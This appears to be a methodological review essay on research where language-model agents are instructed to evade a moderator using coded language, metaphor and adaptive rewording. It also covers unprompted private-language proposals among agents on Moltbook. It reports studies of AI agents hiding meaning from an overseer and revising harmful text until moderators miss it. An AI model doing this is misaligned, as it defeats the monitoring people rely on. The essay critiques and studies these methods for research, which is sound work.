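Hints may be even harder to judge than ordinary texts, because a reader can find a plausible hidden meaning that isn't the intended one. The reviewers also knew that the platform screened conversations with keyword matching and semantic analysis, which would have encouraged them to look for a subtext that a moderator scrolling through thousands of posts might miss.

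The sample contained only GPT-4o's successes, so it can't show whether flagged dialogues were less clear or whether other models wrote differently. It also had no ordinary dialogues for comparison. If reviewers gave an innocent chat about the moon 3.4 for regulatory avoidance, the same score for a password dialogue would mean little. The sample had no real coded messages either, so the claim that the dialogues closely resemble them depends on what reviewers imagined such messages to be like.

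A better study would mix flagged and unflagged dialogues with innocent chats and real coded posts, and would not tell reviewers which was which. Asking the reviewers to state the target information would add a human version of the outside-reader test.

### A sound classification

The strategies are hard to classify because a single message can combine more than one. The buyer who calls a lizard a "unique gem" uses a metaphor, but also describes it fairly literally as basking and blending into its surroundings. If annotators must choose one label for the message, the totals for metaphor and indirect description will depend on which part they focus on.

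Researchers should define the categories before the main analysis and allow a message to have more than one label. The categories could be literal statement, indirect description, metaphor or analogy, euphemism, altered spelling or sound, and invented code word. Annotators also need labels for messages with no relevant content and for those they can't classify. Researchers can develop the definitions on a pilot set, which they should exclude from the final counts.

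The annotators also shouldn't know whether the regulator flagged the dialogue. An annotator who knows the outcome might call a remark about a colourful canvas a thinly disguised literal description if it was flagged, but a metaphor if it passed. Metaphors would then appear to succeed simply because the annotators reserved that label for successful messages.

At least two people should label the same messages independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

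*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, January 2026) presents a carefully annotated benchmark of coded language in Chinese reviews from Google Maps. Of the 7,744 reviews collected, 900 contained coded language. The title comes from a reviewer who disguised a complaint about food with a pun that works only in Chinese. Two annotators marked the exact coded words and assigned them to seven categories based on sound, spelling, symbols or a mixture of languages.

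The annotators' kappa for whether a review was coded was 0.99, which means they disagreed on only about 16 of the 7,744 reviews. With 12% of reviews coded, two people who applied that label at random at that rate would agree on about 80%. The passages the annotators marked overlapped 98% of the time. Their recurring disagreements were about dialect, since an unfamiliar regional spelling can look like a deliberate disguise.

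Wan and colleagues gave each coded passage one category, based on its dominant device, but allowed several categories per review. In one case, a writer replaced part of a word for "silly" with a hamburger emoji because the two sound similar. The substitution relies on both sound and a symbol, but the annotators labelled it only as an emoji substitution. This rule keeps the data tidy but hides some mixed cases. The paper also gives no kappa for the seven categories, which are harder to judge than whether a review is coded at all.

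The researchers then asked five language models to detect the coded reviews. The results for three of them show the range:

| Model | Precision (share of flags that were correct) | Recall (share of coded reviews found) | F1 (combines the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

These precision figures are higher than they would be on ordinary reviews because the benchmark contains a large share of coded ones. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews without preselecting them and found that only 19, or 0.35%, were coded. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews in the benchmark. At the same error rates, only about one in 12 of the ordinary restaurant reviews it flagged would be coded. The true proportion may be higher, because the benchmark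 includes many uncoded reviews that resemble coded ones.

For the simulated dialogues, Wan and colleagues' annotation method is more useful than their seven categories. The categories wouldn't work if applied directly, because none of them covers metaphor or indirect description. Wan and colleagues found most of their examples by searching for known coded expressions, and such a search would miss a reviewer who complained through an original metaphor.

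### Crediting success to a strategy

Even accurate labels of the strategies participants used would not show which ones worked. In every round of the 2025 study, each participant has four strategies for avoiding flags and four for expressing information. If the regulator flags nothing, all four avoidance strategies get credit for a success, even if the participant's messages followed only one.

A useless strategy can therefore have a high success rate. Suppose that rounds with strategy A succeed 50% of the time and rounds without it 10% of the time, while strategy B has no effect. If 80% of the rounds with B also include A, B's success rate will be 42%. The genetic algorithm would then select B more often.

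The same problem affects comparisons between categories. If metaphors become more common in later rounds, they will appear in more successful dialogues, even if the agents improved by saying less about the forbidden subject. The ablation of the genetic algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it compares two ways of updating the whole set.

One solution is to choose a fixed set of strategies and turn each on or off at random in every round. The other strategies would then be equally common, on average, in rounds with and without the one under study. With 750 rounds and a completion rate of about 12%, the difference in completion rate between these two groups of rounds would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, or more if rounds in the same trial are correlated. Effects smaller than about 5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Testing whether two strategies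 work only in combination would take more rounds.

Random switching shows the effect of an instruction, which the participant may not follow. To study the wording itself, researchers can rewrite a message and replay the rest of the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, did this with agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. They changed how simple or polite one speaker's messages were, tried to keep the content the same, and replayed the day from a saved point. To separate the effect of wording from the models' randomness, they also replayed the day without rewriting anything, and 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still changed. Across 4,335 replays, no effect on votes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

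Two researchers categorized the rewrites by hand without knowing which politeness strategy each was supposed to use. They chose the same category for 43 of 52 messages (kappa = 0.77), but agreed much less on whether a rewrite kept the original meaning (kappa = 0.14).

Indirect rewrites were the least successful. Both researchers judged the meaning intact in only one of 13, and Li and colleagues left this strategy out of the replays. The same difficulty would arise in the password game or the pet trade, where indirectness is the main strategy of interest. An indirect hint might draw fewer flags because it contained less information for the partner, so the researchers would also have to check whether the partner's answers got worse.

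## What the simulations show about real platforms and current models

The simulated dialogues mostly provide evidence about what language models can do when told to evade a moderator, such as getting a request for a parrot past the regulator in words the seller understands. Whether people on a real platform would word the request similarly and whether models evade moderators without being told to are separate questions, and each needs different evidence.

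### Ability and inclination

Cai and colleagues instruct every participant to evade the regulator. In the 2025 pet-trade scenario, the buyer's background information states that the platform prohibits animal sales and that the buyer must communicate its request undetected. A participant that succeeds has followed its instructions, so its success is no evidence that the model would try to evade a regulator without being told to.

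Success is good evidence of ability if human labels and chance baselines confirm that the participants broke the rule and understood each other. Failure is weaker evidence of inability because, for example, Qwen-turbo's short dialogues may reflect a lack of skill, but the model might do better with a different prompt or more rounds. A model's confirmed successes therefore set a lower limit on its ability.

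Researchers could measure participants' inclination to evade by telling them about the rule and their task without instructing them to evade. A buyer in that position might drop the request, refuse to take part, ask openly or disguise what it wants. Only the disguise would be evidence of unprompted evasion. Neither study includes this version of the game.

### The effect of refusals

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, which limits what researchers can simulate. In 2024, the GPT models' usage policies ruled out a drug-trafficking scenario. Cai and colleagues kept the pet trade in 2025 and described avoiding drug sales as their own ethical choice. The results therefore come from a forbidden trade that the models would act out, and they may not apply to one that the models are trained to refuse.

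Evasion could be harder or easier when the topic is drugs rather than parrots. Participants might refuse to discuss drugs, and the regulator's safety training probably covered drug sales more than parrot sales. But the models' training data probably contains far more slang for drugs than for parrots, which could make evasion easier.

Refusals can also distort the scores within a game. A participant that declines to discuss any sale gives the regulator nothing to flag, so the round may run its full length and raise the completion rate. If the participant names the animal it refuses to sell, a strict regulator may flag the refusal, which looks like a failed attempt at evasion. Neither paper reports how often participants refused.

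Researchers should count refusals separately for each model, especially when comparing models. Suppose one model refuses in 30% of rounds and achieves joint success in half of the others, while another never refuses and succeeds in 40%. The first model has a lower overall success rate, 35%, even though it succeeds more often in the rounds it attempts.

Some researchers avoid refusals by using a model without the usual safety restrictions. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) uses an "uncensored" version of SOLAR-10B to simulate toxic conversations on social media. The agents' toxicity still depended largely on the wording of the prompt. The researchers compared it with the toxicity of real Reddit comments using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.37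 when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when the prompt allowed it, and 0.07 when the prompt told the model to adjust its toxicity to the character and the situation.

An uncensored model would cause a similar problem in an evasion study, because the researchers' prompt would largely determine how determined the simulated rule-breakers were. An ordinary chatbot may instead behave too well. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that models' training may push simulated populations towards socially acceptable responses, though they say this needs direct testing. If they are right, chatbots will be least realistic when they simulate the users moderators most want to understand.

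### How researchers validate simulated people

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent people. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation, and 15 of those used no other kind. People or other language models judged whether the agents were believable, or the researchers argued that the agents' behaviour resembled a known social pattern. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary.

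When researchers did compare simulated and human behaviour numerically, they often found clear differences. The models' messages were longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. A simulation can apparently also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In one simulation of Reddit, agents copied an initial like or dislike, as people do, but more strongly. Similarly, in Fidone and colleagues' data, the correlation between toxicity and agreeableness was −0.18 among real Reddit users and −0.32 among the agents.

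Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation needs operational validity, the modelling literature's term for output that is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They criticise simulations that test the effect of a platform's algorithm but check only whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Such a test depends on when and how users react to each other, so the style of the posts is usually irrelevant.

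The 2025 evasion study has the same weakness, since its 40 reviewers rated how plausible the dialogues were. To predict how moderation changes language, the researchers need to check whether simulated participants respond to a flag as real users do. A person whose post disappears may reword it, but may also give up, move to another platform or post the same thing again. A simulated participant can't make these choices, because the program always starts another round with the same task. The simulation may therefore overestimate how much rewording moderation causes, even if every reworded message is realistic.

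Cai and colleagues ran 15 trials for each condition, more than most of the reviewed studies. They acknowledge that the agents' strategies may not fully capture human behaviour and propose adding real people to the simulation as participants or regulators. Human participants would be especially useful, because researchers could compare how people and models respond to the same flags.

### Small changes with large effects

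Even a realistic simulation's result may depend on an arbitrary detail. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using two simulations and four models. They ran each condition 30 times and counted each run as one observation.

One simulation was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Every agent received the same description of itself as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two gpt-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The gap between formats was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and only 1 for deepseek-v3.2.

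Other details had little effect. Changing how the agents saw the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. Researchers can't easily predict which details will matter, and testing one model may not reveal a problem in another.

The 2025 ranking of the four participant models may depend on how the prompts were formatted. Cai and colleagues gave all four the same prompt templates, but if each model reacts differently to a prompt's format, an equivalent template could produce a different ranking. Testing three versions of the templates would triple the experiment from 6,000 rounds to 18,000. A smaller test could start with the two models that lasted longest.

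A simulation's sensitivity to its setup can be informative. In their other simulation, Ye and colleagues had 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss the regulation of AI for 15 rounds. When they started with slightly more connections between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Because they had changed the structure of the network, the result may help explain when echo chambers form. Similarly, if evasion changed after the regulator's rule did, that would be a finding about rules, whereas a change caused by reformatting the prompt would be an artefact.

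Ye and colleagues argue that a simulation needs modest checks if it only suggests a hypothesis, more if it explains why something happens, and the most if it guides policy. Cai and colleagues write that their metaphors for pets can help platforms improve monitoring, which is a claim about policy. Their evidence, however, is better suited to suggesting hypotheses.

Taillandier and colleagues similarly consider exploratory simulations defensible if the patterns persist across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts and different models, and if real data could prove the resulting hypotheses wrong. The evasion studies partly meet these conditions, since dialogues grew longer with several models and over repeated trials, but nobody has paraphrased the prompts. Taillandier and colleagues also conclude that current methods don't support precise numerical forecasts, which would include predicting how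 many posts will evade a new filter.

### Comparisons that a platform cannot make

The best argument for simulation is that researchers can rerun the same conversation with and without a moderator. A real platform can't do this, although it can apply different rules to different groups of users. Outside researchers have even less control over a real platform, because platforms restrict their access to data.

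Fidone and colleagues built a simulator that reruns the same conversation with and without moderation. Thirty agents with varied personalities and backgrounds post and comment over 50 time steps. In the parallel version, the same agents make the same choices about when to post and which comments to answer, but a moderator responds to toxic messages. The program fixes the randomness in the model's output, so the same input produces the same text in both versions. The texts differ only when moderation has changed something an agent remembers or reads.

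The researchers ran five such simulations. Banning agents after their second toxic message roughly halved total toxicity, but also removed 45% of all posts and comments, many of them harmless. A standard warning had no consistent effect. When the moderating model chose the tone, personalised warnings reduced toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of the five simulations and had no effect in the fifth. Only one of these reductions was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that personalised warnings work is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

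The design shows that moderation caused the differences within the simulation, but not that people would react to a warning as the agents did. Fidone and colleagues compared the agents' ordinary toxicity with Reddit data. They acknowledge that they still need to compare the agents' reactions to moderation, which are the subject of the experiment, with real people's.

An evasion study could use the same method to replay a round with and without a flag, or under two versions of a rule. The existing studies can't be replayed this way. Cai and colleagues set no random seed (the number that makes a random process repeatable) and used commercial models, which the companies may update without notice. Using a downloadable model with a fixed seed would avoid both problems.

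### Data for validating a simulated strategy

To find out whether people use a simulated strategy, researchers would need posts from before and after a known change in a platform's rules. They would also need the posts that the platform removed, because they can't tell from the surviving posts which strategies failed. Zhao's video captions, for example, come from videos that viewers could still watch. Researchers would also need to know what the writers meant and whether their intended readers understood. Posts on a similar topic that the new rule didn't affect would help separate the effect of the rule from ordinary changes in slang.

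The fairest test would be to run the simulation before the rule changed and publish the mix of strategies it produced as a forecast. Suppose 60% of the simulated messages used metaphor, but only 15% of 500 reworded real posts did after the change. The standard error of the real figure would be about 1.6 percentage points, so chance couldn't explain the difference. The simulation should also be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as one that assumes the mix will stay the same. Taillandier and colleagues similarly argue that simulations meant to explain behaviour should explain more than simple models without language-model agents.

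Research on human users suggests that the simulated mix of evasion methods is unrealistic. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) summarises research that found wordplay, digits, symbols and emojis on TikTok. These devices mostly alter or replace single words, whereas the simulated participants preferred metaphors that extend over whole sentences. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes users referring to a person without naming them, which is closer to what the simulated participants did.

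Part of the contrast may come from how researchers collect data. An altered word is easy to search for once someone has noticed it, but an original metaphor may occur only once. A fair comparison would therefore require people to read a random sample of posts. *Stronger Together* points out an advantage of word-level devices for validation, which is that linguists can trace their development using existing models of word formation. Researchers could check whether simulated and real code words develop in the same way, if they could get the agents to produce enough code words.

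### Newer moderators

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that recent language-model moderators miss far more harmful text when someone revises it in response to the moderators' decisions. The study included no innocent text, so it doesn't show how often the same moderators would raise false alarms.

The result suggests that adapting to a moderator's decisions still helps agents evade it when the moderator is a much newer model than GPT-3.5 or gpt-4o-mini. As in the simulations, the agents were told to evade moderation.

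### Unprompted behaviour on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers can look for behaviour they didn't ask for. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) analyses about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments from the site's first six months, January to July 2026. The researchers neither created nor controlled the agents.

If an agent on a real platform proposes a new language that people can't read, the proposal shows only that the agent has written about a language. A program could easily count such posts, and they might look like unprompted evasion. But a language is in use when other agents put its expressions into their own messages with the same meanings, and when those messages change what their readers do. A comment that welcomes the idea in plain English meets neither condition.

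A useful count would therefore separate posts that discuss private languages from those that propose words or rules for one. It would also record whether the proposer used the words again and whether anyone else did. To check whether the words had a stable meaning, researchers could give some agents the original message and others an altered one, much as in the message swaps for the password game.

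Most exchanges on Moltbook seem too brief for two agents to develop a language together. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents almost never reciprocated comments on their posts. Reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* also found that one-way exchanges dominated Moltbook, while reciprocal ones were much more common on Reddit. Expressions could still spread if many agents read and copied the same post, so researchers would have to look for copying as well as conversation.

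Even a widely copied expression might have started with a person. An agent's owner can tell it to write about secret languages, and readers of the post wouldn't see the instruction. *The Moltbook Illusion* looked for indirect signs of such instructions in six topics that spread widely on the site. For four of them, either the first agents to post did so at irregular times, unlike agents on an automatic schedule, or the topic declined sharply after the site went offline and restarted. The site's design had encouraged a fifth topic, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. These signs don't prove that people were responsible, since a passing fad would also decline, but they make it unsafe to assume that a popular topic was the agents' own idea.

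Counting posts can also exaggerate how common a behaviour is. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one Moltbook account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. If that account had promoted a new language, thousands of posts might have reflected one owner's instructions. Researchers should count accounts as well as posts, and ideally owners, since one person may run several agents. The paper also doesn't establish that all the accounts belonged to AI agents.

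Even if many agents adopted a new language without human prompting, they might do so for reasons other than evasion, such as brevity. To call it evasion, researchers would have to identify a rule or overseer that the agents were avoiding and show that an outside reader got less information from the messages than the agents did.
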